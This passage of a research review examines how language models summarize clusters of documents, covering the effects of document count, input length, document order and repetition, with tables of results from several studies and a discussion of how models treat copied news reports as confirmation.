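3. Search for the most informative set of sentences that is still no more informative than any of the documents. Its information is the redundancy. The union comes from the opposite search, for the least informative set that is at least as informative as every document.
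4. Subtract. A document's unique information is its total minus the redundancy, and synergy is the total for all documents together minus the union.

Mascarell and colleagues applied this to human summaries, usually 100 for each combination of dataset and number of sources. In Multi-News and a collection from Wikinews, redundancy fell and unique information rose as the number of sources increased from two to ten. They conclude that each source contributes more individually when there are more sources.

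The definitions alone would produce much of this result. Redundancy means information that every source shares. A fact with an 80% chance of appearing in any given document has a 64% chance of appearing in both of two documents but only an 11% chance of appearing in all ten. All other information counts as "unique", so a fact in nine of ten documents is unique to each of the nine. The trend is consistent with a growing U(n), but it would also appear if every fact in the summary came from most of the documents.

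Mascarell and colleagues also found essentially no synergy in any of the four datasets they examined, which would mean that people almost never write anything that depends on combining documents. However, their method probably cannot detect synergy. When they checked it on a reading test whose questions require information from several sentences, synergy averaged 0.28 for correct answers, 0.26 for wrong answers and 0.24 for questions about a different passage, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

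### Do models write enough points?

In the test with two to ten documents, the models could write as many points as they liked. Belem and colleagues suspected that recall fell because the models misjudged how many to write. They divided the number of points written by the number expected, and found that the drops in recall coincided with changes in this ratio. Across the experiment, though, all the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to write too many points, rather than too few. With two documents, the models tended to write more points than there were facts to report.

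Recall is easier when a model writes more points than there are relevant facts. If it writes eight points for five facts, three points can match no fact and the summary can still cover all five. As documents are added, the number of facts approaches the number of points, and points that match no fact start to reduce coverage. Suppose a model writes ten points about ten news articles, which contain 9.2 relevant facts on average. If 30% of its points match no relevant fact, the remaining seven can cover only about three quarters of the facts, assuming one fact per point.

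This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. A direct test would ask the same model for more points on the same documents. Belem and colleagues instead cut the lists for two documents to their first five points. For news, recall fell by up to 5.7 points and the hallucination rate by up to 6.1. The points they cut contained some of the expected facts, but also a good deal of filler.

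An early trial by Belem and colleagues suggests that models are poor at fitting length to content. The researchers set a limit of 300 words, enough for nearly all the expected facts. Most models treated the limit as a target and wrote up to 200 words more than necessary, especially when there were few documents. Replacing the limit with a request for a concise summary shortened the output by 50 to 150 words.

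SummHay sets the requested number of points equal to the number of expected facts, so the summarizer doesn't have to guess how many to include. Laban and colleagues specified the number because length is a known source of bias in scoring summaries, and they expected the task to be harder if the number weren't given. Coverage still averaged only 62% with all 100 documents, although errors in the generated documents probably made a perfect score unattainable.

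Longer points did not help much either. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the longest of any model, averaging 38 words, but covered less than Claude 3 Opus, which averaged 29.

So the fixed-length ceiling can't explain why coverage fell in either test. SummHay allowed a point for every fact, and in the smaller test the models could have written longer lists.

### Letting the summary grow

To include every fact in the earlier example, a summary would need 19 points for two documents, 50 for ten and 102 for fifty. The number of points per document falls from nearly ten to about two. A fixed word count is therefore too short for large clusters, while a summary set at a fixed percentage of the input becomes longer than necessary.

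Work on long single texts gives some idea of what longer summaries gain and lose. *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026) tests a method that processes meeting transcripts in segments. For transcripts of more than 10,000 tokens, the base model wrote summaries less than 1% as long as the source, and its relevance scores fell as the transcripts got longer. The segment method's summaries averaged 4.66% of the source's length, and its relevance scores held steady.

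The human-written reference summaries for these meetings average 0.62% of the source length, so the segment method's summaries were more than seven times as long. The method also changed how the model read the transcript, so the steady scores could come from the extra length, the segments or both.

Longer summaries seem to become less reliable towards the end. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, allowing each summary to be up to 30% as long as its source. The overall faithfulness of summaries by Llama 3.1 (8B) stayed between 79% and 87%, with no trend as the input grew. But when they split each summary into fifths and tested its claims with an entailment model, the score for the longest texts fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last.

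Most of the models Yang and colleagues tested had this problem, though Mistral 7B largely did not. Human summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline is probably not just a feature of how summaries end. Yang and colleagues did not measure coverage, so it is unclear how many more facts the longer summaries included.

Users may also find it hard to get the length they want. In *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests whether models follow length instructions, even the best models scored below 50 on length when the input exceeded 5,000 words, which is less than the length of ten ordinary news articles.

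## Is the harm done by the number of documents, their length or their order?

Adding documents also makes the input longer and changes where each fact sits in it. Researchers who tried to vary one of these at a time found that length and order can each do harm alone, though how much differs greatly between models. The evidence that the number of documents matters in itself is weaker, because the main experiment on it also changed what the documents were about. Much of this work uses question answering, where a model must find a single answer, so it applies to summaries only indirectly.

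### Fewer documents, same length

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the length of the input fixed. Its questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For example, to give the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics, a model must find that the Games were in St. Louis, that St. Louis is in Missouri, and how warm Missouri is in summer. In one collection, MuSiQue, each question comes with 20 paragraphs from different articles, and 2 to 4 of them contain the needed facts. In the other, 2WikiMultiHopQA, each question comes with 10 paragraphs, and 2 are needed. The remaining paragraphs in both collections are distractors on related topics.

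The researchers removed distractors at random, going from 20 documents to 15, 10, 8 and finally only the needed ones (or from 10 to 8, 4 and 2). After each cut, they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia pages until the input was as long as before. They also kept the needed facts in roughly the same places. If only length and position mattered, the scores should have stayed the same.

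Most models scored higher when they received only the documents needed to answer the question. The score was the word overlap (F1) between the model's answer and the correct one, and it typically rose by 5% to 10% on MuSiQue and by 10% to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The large models were Llama 3.3 (70B), Gemma 2 (27B), Qwen 2.5 (72B) and GPT-4o. Smaller models from the same families showed the same pattern more weakly. Qwen 2.5 and the older Qwen 2 were exceptions, scoring about the same however many documents they received.

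Levy and colleagues also split the MuSiQue results for one model, Llama 3.1 (70B), by the length of the input.

| Input length in tokens | 2–4 documents | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 2,500–3,000 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Over 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

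In the first three rows, most of the drop comes after the eighth document. In the last row the scores hardly drop, which is odd if long inputs and many documents worsen each other's effects. The scores also get lower down each column, but the rows contain different questions, and the longer ones may be harder.

The models were not answering from memory. Given the questions with no documents at all, none scored above 0.08.

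### What the extra documents were about

The cuts changed the content of the input as well as the number of documents. A distractor about a different Olympics names another host city, while another paragraph from the page on St. Louis probably doesn't. The inputs with fewer documents therefore also contained fewer plausible wrong answers.

Levy and colleagues replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia paragraphs. As the number of documents rose, the large models did better on MuSiQue but much worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. If the number of documents were harmful in itself, scores should have fallen on both.

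Levy and colleagues think the difference arises because the needed paragraphs run to about ten sentences in MuSiQue but only two in 2WikiMultiHopQA. When the needed text is that short, related text may help a model even if it does not contain the answer. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their main result. The padding in the two-document version comes from the same pages as the needed facts, so it is probably the most helpful related text. Each added document displaces some of this padding, so some of the 20% drop may be due to losing useful background.

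The documents' similarity to the question seems to matter more than their number on MuSiQue, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A cleaner test would change only how the text is divided, for example by presenting one long article as ten short documents with their own headings.

Another problem is that GPT-4o did much worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini when given only the needed paragraphs. It scored 0.35 against 0.62 on MuSiQue, and 0.20 against 0.65 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Levy and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfits. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o too often replied that the documents did not contain the answer, which the instructions allowed.

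It is hard to say what this means for summaries. The documents in a news cluster resemble one another far more than 20 Wikipedia paragraphs do, so a model that confuses similar documents should have more trouble with them. But an extra news article usually adds something to report, which an extra distractor in question answering never does. The question-answering inputs were also short, averaging 2,400 tokens in MuSiQue and 1,845 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, about the length of two news articles.

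### Length with nothing to distract

In the same experiments, models scored much higher when given only the paragraphs they needed than when given any of the padded versions. Extra text can evidently do harm even when it comes from very few documents. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether it does this by distracting the model or by making the input longer.

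In one experiment, researchers split short problems into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of padding after the evidence and before the question. The problems came from school mathematics, multiple-choice exams and coding, plus a simple task in which the model sees the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. At first, the padding was essays by the investor Paul Graham.

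In a separate test, the models had to recite the evidence and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 (8B) could do this for 970 of 1,000 exam problems, as many as without padding, yet its accuracy on the same problems was 24.2% lower. On the sums, adding 7,000 tokens of essays cut its accuracy from 96% to 37%, while recitation fell by only 8 points. The added text hurt the model's ability to use the numbers much more than its ability to find them.

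Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space. With 30,000 blank tokens, Llama still lost 48 points on the sums, and Mistral 7B lost 30 on the mathematics. When they moved the evidence to the end, right beside the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. They also masked the padding so that the model could not take any information from it. This left the evidence and question the same as in the short problem, only further apart.

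The table gives accuracy without padding and with 30,000 tokens of padding. The padding was blank for the two larger models and masked for the two smaller ones.

| Model | Padding | Sums | Mathematics | Exam questions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Blank | 100 → 100 | 87.8 → 80.8 | 82.4 → 81.4 | 68.3 → 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Blank | 100 → 100 | 83.2 → 89.4 | 81.9 → 78.0 | 86.0 → 84.2 |
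| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Masked | 97.0 → 47.0 | 86.1 → 66.5 | 62.8 → 41.7 | 57.3 → 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Masked | 66.0 → 32.0 | 64.5 → 49.4 | 53.8 → 42.0 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

Length alone clearly harms the two small models. Du and colleagues link this to training, which leaves models less used to some positions in the input than to others. But the masked results may exaggerate the harm. Llama lost 50 points on coding with masked padding but only 19.4 with blank padding. Masking removes even the slight distraction of the blanks, so it should not make a model do worse than blank padding does. The mask itself probably makes the input unusual for the model.

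The effect is small for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and Gemini improved on mathematics. The results for a Claude model are hard to use. Its accuracy on exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it stopped giving answers in a usable form. Its published scores for sums and coding are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

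Including facts in a summary is more like reciting evidence than using it to solve a problem, and recitation declined little with length. This suggests that length alone would only slightly reduce how many facts a summary covers, though it might do more harm where the model has to combine facts. However, the evidence in this test was a single unbroken passage in an easy position, while the facts for a summary are scattered through the whole input.

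Du and colleagues propose having the model first recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only the recited text. On math problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached with no padding. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on questions about sets of documents. The method depends on accurate recitation and on most of the input being irrelevant, but much less of the input can be discarded when the task is to summarize a whole cluster of documents.

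### Lost in the middle

The best-known order effect is called "lost in the middle", after the title of a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models were most accurate when the answer was near the beginning or end of the input and less accurate when it was in between, as Ma (2025) recounts in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*.

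An order effect can make summaries worse as documents are added, because a larger share of the documents fall between the first and the last. Suppose a model covers 80% of the facts in the first and last documents and 60% of those in the others. It would cover 80% of a two-document cluster, 64% of a ten-document cluster, where eight documents are in the middle, and just over 60% of a hundred-document cluster, so most of the loss would happen by the tenth document. But if the model favours the first and last tenths of the input, whatever its length, the order effect makes summaries of larger clusters worse only if the model also covers less of the middle as the input grows.

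The dip may have a structural cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) analyses transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and derives that the middle of the input has less influence on the output than either end even before training starts. In its measurements, the dip became relatively deeper over the first 100 steps of training. The paper leaves open whether training designed to remove the dip could do so.

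*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews research in which some models favoured the beginning of the input and others the end, with the preference shifting towards the end as inputs got longer. It also cites a finding that position has little effect in practical retrieval, where misleading passages sit in the favoured positions about as often as useful ones.

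### Order and coverage in SummHay

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of document order in their hundred-document collections by comparing an arbitrary order with two sorted ones, in which the documents relevant to the question came either first or last. The table below gives the joint scores, and its last column repeats the scores for relevant documents alone.

| Model | Arbitrary order | Relevant first | Relevant last | Relevant only |
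|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 13.8 | 24.1 | 43.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 18.0 | 20.4 | 28.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.9 | 47.1 | 38.9 | 44.6 |

Moving the relevant documents to the end recovered about 40% of the score that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had lost when given all hundred documents. The number of documents and the length of the input were the same in each order, so neither can explain the gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with the relevant documents at the beginning, and scored higher that way than with the relevant documents alone. This is possible because the smaller input left out some relevant documents.

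Sorting also puts the relevant documents together, which may make them easier to compare and cite. All three models did at least slightly better with either sorted order than with the arbitrary one. Laban and colleagues think the results confirm the lost-in-the-middle effect, but they did not try grouping the relevant documents in the middle, so they could not show that the middle was the worst place. It is also unclear how much coverage the sorting restored, since citation accounted for most of the loss in this task.

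### Order and faithfulness

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether summaries are less faithful to documents in some positions than in others, and they included middle positions. Their six collections included news clusters of five and ten articles, groups of five scientific abstracts, long papers divided into five sections, and SummHay.

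Measuring faithfulness by position takes care because an accurate summary can score poorly against each document. Suppose a summary has five sentences, each of which accurately reports a different one of five documents. If a checker compares the whole summary with any one document, only one sentence in five has support, and the score is 20%. Wan and colleagues therefore used an entailment model to score each sentence against every document and kept the highest score. The document with that score is probably the one the sentence is about.

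On four of the six collections, most models were more faithful to the first and last documents than to those in between. For Mixtral, the advantage was mainly at the beginning. On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were less faithful to documents in the middle. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to those documents, though less faithful overall.

Wan and colleagues then ranked the documents by importance, measured by how closely each resembled the reference summary, and had GPT-4o summarise them with the most important first, in the middle or last. The table shows how faithful the resulting summaries were.

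| Collection | Original order | Most important first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (sections of a paper) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (sections of a paper) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Multi-News | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst place for important documents in Multi-News and Multi-XScience, but the best, by a small margin, for the scientific papers. On SummHay, GPT-4o did worst with the important documents at the beginning and best with them at the end, a difference of 21.9 points. It seems to give more weight to the end of a very long input, which also fits its results in the test by Laban and colleagues. Wan and colleagues write that GPT-4o was generally most faithful with the original order or with the important documents first, but in their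 figures, putting the important documents first never gave the best result.

They also built up clusters one document at a time and scored a new summary at each step. On Multi-News, faithfulness rose for most models as the number of articles grew from one to five. On the scientific papers, it fell at first and then recovered. They think this may happen because models start to concentrate on the latest text once the input reaches a certain length. Another possible explanation is the scoring method. Each sentence gets its highest score over all the documents, so every added document is another that might support a doubtful sentence.

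### A first-article effect in news

Ma's own, more recent experiment used 120 real American news articles on abortion, sorted by hand into articles supporting abortion rights, articles opposing them and neutral reports. Ma grouped them into 40 sets of three, with one of each kind and similar lengths, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders. This produced 240 summaries of similar length. Each article appeared in every position, so any consistent difference between positions must come from the order.

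By BERTScore, the summaries were closer to whichever article came first. The first article scored 0.021 to 0.038 higher than the second or third. Scores for the second and third did not reliably differ, so the pattern is a preference for the beginning rather than a dip in the middle.

Position had a modest effect, accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores for supportive and neutral articles and about 4% for opposing ones. Ma found no significant effect on ROUGE-L or on an entailment score. The statistical test pooled all the articles, even though each one appeared in every position. Comparing each article only with itself across positions would have removed the large differences between articles and might have revealed smaller effects.

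On a subject like abortion, even a slight bias could matter, because readers of a supposedly neutral overview cannot see which article the model was given first. Ma also cites Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), who found that when tweets were grouped by dialect, summaries could favour whichever group came first.

### What reordering and prompting repair

Reordering can help when only some of the documents matter, as in SummHay, but the best order depends on the model. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did best with the relevant documents last, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with them first. On Multi-News and Multi-XScience, summaries were less faithful with each of the three sorted orders than with the original random order. These experiments also used information that an ordinary user does not have. Laban and colleagues knew where they had planted each fact, and Wan and colleagues used the reference summary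 to rank documents. If every document matters equally, reordering only changes which ones end up in the middle.

Wan and colleagues also tried instructing GPT-4o to focus on the documents at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. This helped somewhat with the beginning and the end, but the instruction to focus on the middle improved faithfulness there on only two of the five collections tested. The instructions evidently affected the summaries, though not always as intended. On PubMed, the middle benefited most from the instruction to focus on the top, and on DiverseSumm, the ten-article news collection, it benefited most from the instruction to focus on the bottom.

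GPT-4o wrote less faithful summaries with more elaborate methods than with a plain prompt on all five collections. One method summarised the documents in different orders and then combined the results. Another updated a running summary after each document, and its output tended to reflect mainly the first or last document.

### Do models of 2026 still show the effect?

The effect of position has nearly disappeared in English for the largest models on the original kind of test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 500 questions per language, each with 20 documents. One document contained the answer, and they tried that document in five positions. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

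| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

A 2-point gap on 500 questions is about ten answers, which could easily be chance. These models answered without extended reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering are nearly immune to position effects.

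That conclusion is too broad. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of other text and found that some recent models' accuracy differed greatly between the two positions. The other text consisted of similar problems, either with worked solutions or with no answers. The table shows accuracy for the four newest models. All except GLM-5.1 had extended reasoning turned on.

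| Model | Worked solutions, 64,000 tokens: end → middle | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end → middle | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 68 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 → 96 | 98 → 78 | 98 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 64 | 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 → 68 | 100 → 44 | 100 |

Each figure comes from only 50 problems, but the largest drops are far too big to be chance. Three of the four models did well among 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, while all four did much worse among just 8,000 tokens of unanswered problems. For those three, the kind of surrounding text mattered more than its length. Length mattered a lot for the fourth, an older model called MiMo-v2-Flash, whose drop among worked solutions grew from 12 points at 8,000 tokens to 88 at 64,000.

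Many of these errors were probably answers to the wrong problem. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought accuracy back to within 4 points of its normal level in all nine models at 8,000 tokens, but repeating it in the middle helped less.

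This resembles the result on MuSiQue, where similar documents did harm but random ones did not. It also suggests putting the request for a summary after the documents, or repeating it there. But neither test of the 2026 models involved writing a summary. A model that can find one answer anywhere in 20 documents may still give the first article more weight when it has to combine them all, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with only three articles.

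## What does repetition across documents do to a summary?

A fact that many documents report is usually important, so a summariser can use repetition to decide what to include. But repeated facts also take up space in the input without adding information, can appear twice in the summary, and can crowd out facts that only one document reports. Counting reports is also misleading when documents copy one another, because ten newspapers that carry the same agency story are really one source.

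### Why frequent facts are usually important

Nenkova, Vanderwende and McKeown (2006), in *A Compositional Context Sensitive Multi-document Summarizer*, tested how well a word's frequency in the source articles predicts whether people use it in a summary. They used 30 news clusters of about ten articles, each with four human summaries of 100 words. Nouns, verbs and adjectives that all four writers used occurred in the articles 31 times on average, compared with five times for those that only one writer used and twice for those that nobody used.

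A word can recur without the same fact recurring, so they also looked at 11 clusters in which annotators had marked individual facts. Of the five most repeated facts in each cluster, 96% appeared in at least one human summary. The correlation between how often the articles stated a fact and how many writers included it was 0.64, so frequency is a good predictor of what people include, but not the only factor. One writer seemed to try to cover every topic, even those the articles mentioned only once. That writer's summaries fitted a word-frequency model worse than those of any of the 16 automatic systems in the comparison.

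Frequency probably works for news because each newsroom decides what a story cannot leave out, and most choose the same central facts. It also becomes more reliable as documents are added, so in this respect a larger cluster makes the summariser's job easier. In the earlier example, a central fact has an 80% chance of appearing in any one document and a minor fact has a 5% chance. With two documents, about 13 facts appear only once, and the three central ones among them cannot be identified by counting. With ten documents, nearly every central fact appears at least five times and minor facts almost never do.

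Some frequent facts are of little use to the reader, though. News stories, for example, repeat a lot of background that the reader may already know. Counting also works against important facts that only one document reports, like the side effect in the earlier example.

### Repetition inside the summary

A summariser that picks the most frequent content tends to pick it more than once. Nenkova and Vanderwende introduced a simple method called SumBasic in 2005, and Nenkova and colleagues tested a version of it that works as follows:

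1. Give each content word w the probability p(w) = n/N, where n is the number of times it occurs in the cluster and N is the number of content words in total.
2. Score each sentence by the average probability of its content words.
3. Copy the best sentence into the summary.
4. Cut the probability of every word in that sentence to 0.0001, and return to step 2 until the summary is full.

Ten of the summaries contained 13 repeated facts in total without step 4 and 3 with it. The ROUGE-1 score also rose, from 0.252 to 0.280, presumably because new content replaced the repeated facts.

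A summary that avoids repetition doesn't always get a higher overlap score. In a 2005 evaluation of ten systems, the one with the highest ROUGE-2 score repeated an average of 3.4 facts per 100-word summary. SumBasic repeated 0.6 and scored lower.

Language models also repeat themselves. *Rethinking Transformer-Based Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition in generated summaries correlates with high model uncertainty scores. This doesn't establish whether uncertainty leads to repetition, or whether repetitive source documents lead to either.

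Deleting repeats after the summary is written does not help much. Belem and colleagues used a language model to find and remove redundant bullet points from summaries of two documents, and F1 changed by less than one point. They suspect the model was poor at identifying redundancy. Many bullet points also mixed old information with new, which made it hard to delete one without the other.

### Maximal marginal relevance

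The best-known way to avoid repetition is to lower a sentence's score if it resembles something already in the summary. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, called their version maximal marginal relevance, or MMR. It picks sentences (or whole documents) one at a time by the rule

$$\text{next} = \arg\max_{D_i \in R \setminus S}\left[\lambda\,\text{Sim}_1(D_i, Q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{D_j \in S}\text{Sim}_2(D_i, D_j)\right]$$

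Here R is the set of candidates, S is the set of those already picked, and Q is the user's query. Sim₁ measures how relevant a candidate is to the query, and Sim₂ measures how similar it is to one already picked. The formula uses Sim₂ only for the closest match in S. The user sets λ between 0, where only novelty counts, and 1, where only relevance counts.

Suppose the query is about a bridge collapse and λ is 0.7. The similarity is 0.95 between A and B and 0.30 between A and C. These similarities and the relevance figures below are invented.

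| Sentence | Relevance | Score, first pick | Score, second pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Floodwater destroyed the bridge on Tuesday, killing four people. | 0.80 | 0.56 | already picked |
| B. Four people died on Tuesday when floodwater destroyed the bridge. | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.55 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.26 |
| C. Inspectors had found cracks in the foundations in March. | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.33 |

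Sentence A goes in first because no sentence has a penalty yet. B is almost as relevant, but it loses 0.285 for resembling A. C loses only 0.09, so it goes in second.

With these figures, B ranks above C whenever λ is above about 0.78. Even when B ranks below C, it would still be added third if there were room, because MMR only ranks sentences. According to Nenkova and colleagues, many systems therefore reject any sentence whose similarity to the summary exceeds a fixed threshold.

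There was little early evidence that MMR improves summaries of document clusters. Carbonell and Goldstein wrote that MMR helped most clearly with these summaries, but they reported no scores for them. Nenkova and colleagues describe a later test on 25 clusters of ten articles, in which summaries scored the same with and without MMR. The score measured similarity to a human-made extract and may not have penalised repetition, since a repeated word still matches. MMR can also do harm when a sentence differs from an earlier one only in an updated death toll, because it treats the newer sentence as a near-duplicate.

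### When ten reports are one source

Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many matching articles. Most groups of copies involved two outlets, but 165 involved 11 to 50.

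Of the 150 matched pairs that were labelled by type, 52 were agency stories, 40 were content shared between newspapers with the same owner, and 22 were other licensed material. Another 27 were false matches, all due to standard text such as login pages.

Statisticians have a formula for how much such reports are worth together, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite. If k reports are equally reliable and their errors are normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ between any two, they are worth as much as

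$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent reports. Ten reports with unrelated errors are worth ten. At a correlation of 0.1 they are worth 5.3, at 0.5 they are worth 1.8, and if all ten are copies they are worth one. Even modest dependence removes much of the value of a large cluster as confirmation.

If ten editors chose to print the same copied fact, it may be important, but the number of copies is not evidence of whether it is true.

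### Do language models count copies as confirmation?

Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
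|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 0 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 62 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 100 | 0 |

Copies had a very large effect on the two small models, and telling those models that the copies came from one source made no significant difference. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report, so copies could have little further effect.

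Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are harder to interpret. It accepted more claims when the wording differed, but different wording doesn't make reports independent, because newspapers often rewrite agency copy. With the note, it rejected every claim, true or false, although it had accepted 64% of the false ones when given only one report. It seems to have treated the note as evidence against the claim, rather than as a reason to count the three reports as one.

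Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, compared paraphrases with separate documents. Four models answered contested yes-or-no questions, then received documents that all opposed their answer. Separate documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, and paraphrases of a single document did so in 70% to 77%. With 200 questions, the smaller gaps could be chance, but paraphrases changed more answers in all four models. The collection has only four or five documents on each side of a question on average, so the models may have seen more paraphrases than separate documents. Repetition had less effect when the models started with one document from each side.

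*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that repeated text matters more than the number of sources. It tested 13 open models on two tables that disagreed about a fictional person or thing, one from a government agency and one from a social media user. The models generally chose the government's version. When the user's table appeared twice under the same username, all 13 switched to the user's version. But when two different users were named above a single copy of the table, the models still chose the government's. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, though usually not enough. Training one small model further and adding a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by almost 80%.

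Other work suggests that models discount copies to some extent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models gave exact repetitions much less weight than the paper's formula for single messages predicted.

Some of the newest models can combine several reports from one source almost perfectly when the prompt shows that the reports' errors are unrelated. Shao and colleagues set up problems with two sources and three reports from each. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt gave the correlation between reports from the same source. If a source's three reports agree, they should count as 3.0 independent reports at a correlation of zero, 1.7 at 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6 and 1.0 if they are exact copies.

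When reports from the same source were uncorrelated, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without help. Telling them to count each source once made their answers worse, because they followed the instruction and discarded real evidence. On the same problems, the instruction improved the answers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which had been less accurate without it. It made the answers of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 worse when reports were uncorrelated but better when they were exact copies. The instruction is right for reprints, but not for three articles in one newspaper that rely on different witnesses.

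News articles do not state how correlated they are, so a summariser has to work out who copied whom and then allow for it in the summary. Models may recognise the copying but fail to allow for it. A systematic review would count a clinical trial once, even if several publications reported it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much credit to several publications from one trial even when they could recognise the shared origin.

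The task in all these tests was to give an answer or a verdict, not a summary. But summarising involves a similar choice about whether to state a claim as fact, attribute it to one report or leave it out.

### Asking only for shared facts

A cautious reader might ask for only the facts that more than one document reports. Belem and colleagues tested this kind of request on the same groups of two to ten documents they used in their main experiment. They counted a bullet point as correct only if it matched a fact that at least two documents shared.

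The instruction made the summaries shorter, but the hallucination rate rose by about 10 points for news and 4 for conversations. Recall rose by about 7 points for news and fell by 3 for conversations.

Most of the additional errors were probably facts from a single document rather than inventions. When the researchers read summaries of two news articles, 71% to 86% of each model's errors were failures to follow the instructions, and at least four fifths of those were facts that the documents did not share. Fabrications made up less than 3%. This test was also stricter than the main one, because it counted a true fact from a single document as an error. The models wrote less, as asked, but were poor at identifying which facts appeared in more than one document.

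In real news, even a perfect list of the facts that documents share would give only limited reassurance, because two articles that copy the same agency story share every fact in it.

### Removing copies before summarising

Removing copies from the input seems safer than asking a model to discount them. Metales and colleagues grouped articles that shared most of their five-word sequences and showed the model only the earliest article in each group. In a simulated news stream, models then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims, and at most about 4 points fewer of the true claims.

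Matching word sequences works only if the copier keeps the wording. The method found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten, and it did no better on rewrites by two other models. Metales and colleagues therefore added a check for new names, dates and figures. If E(o) is the set of these in the earlier report, along with any quotations, and E(r) is the set in the later one, the novelty of the later report is

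$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

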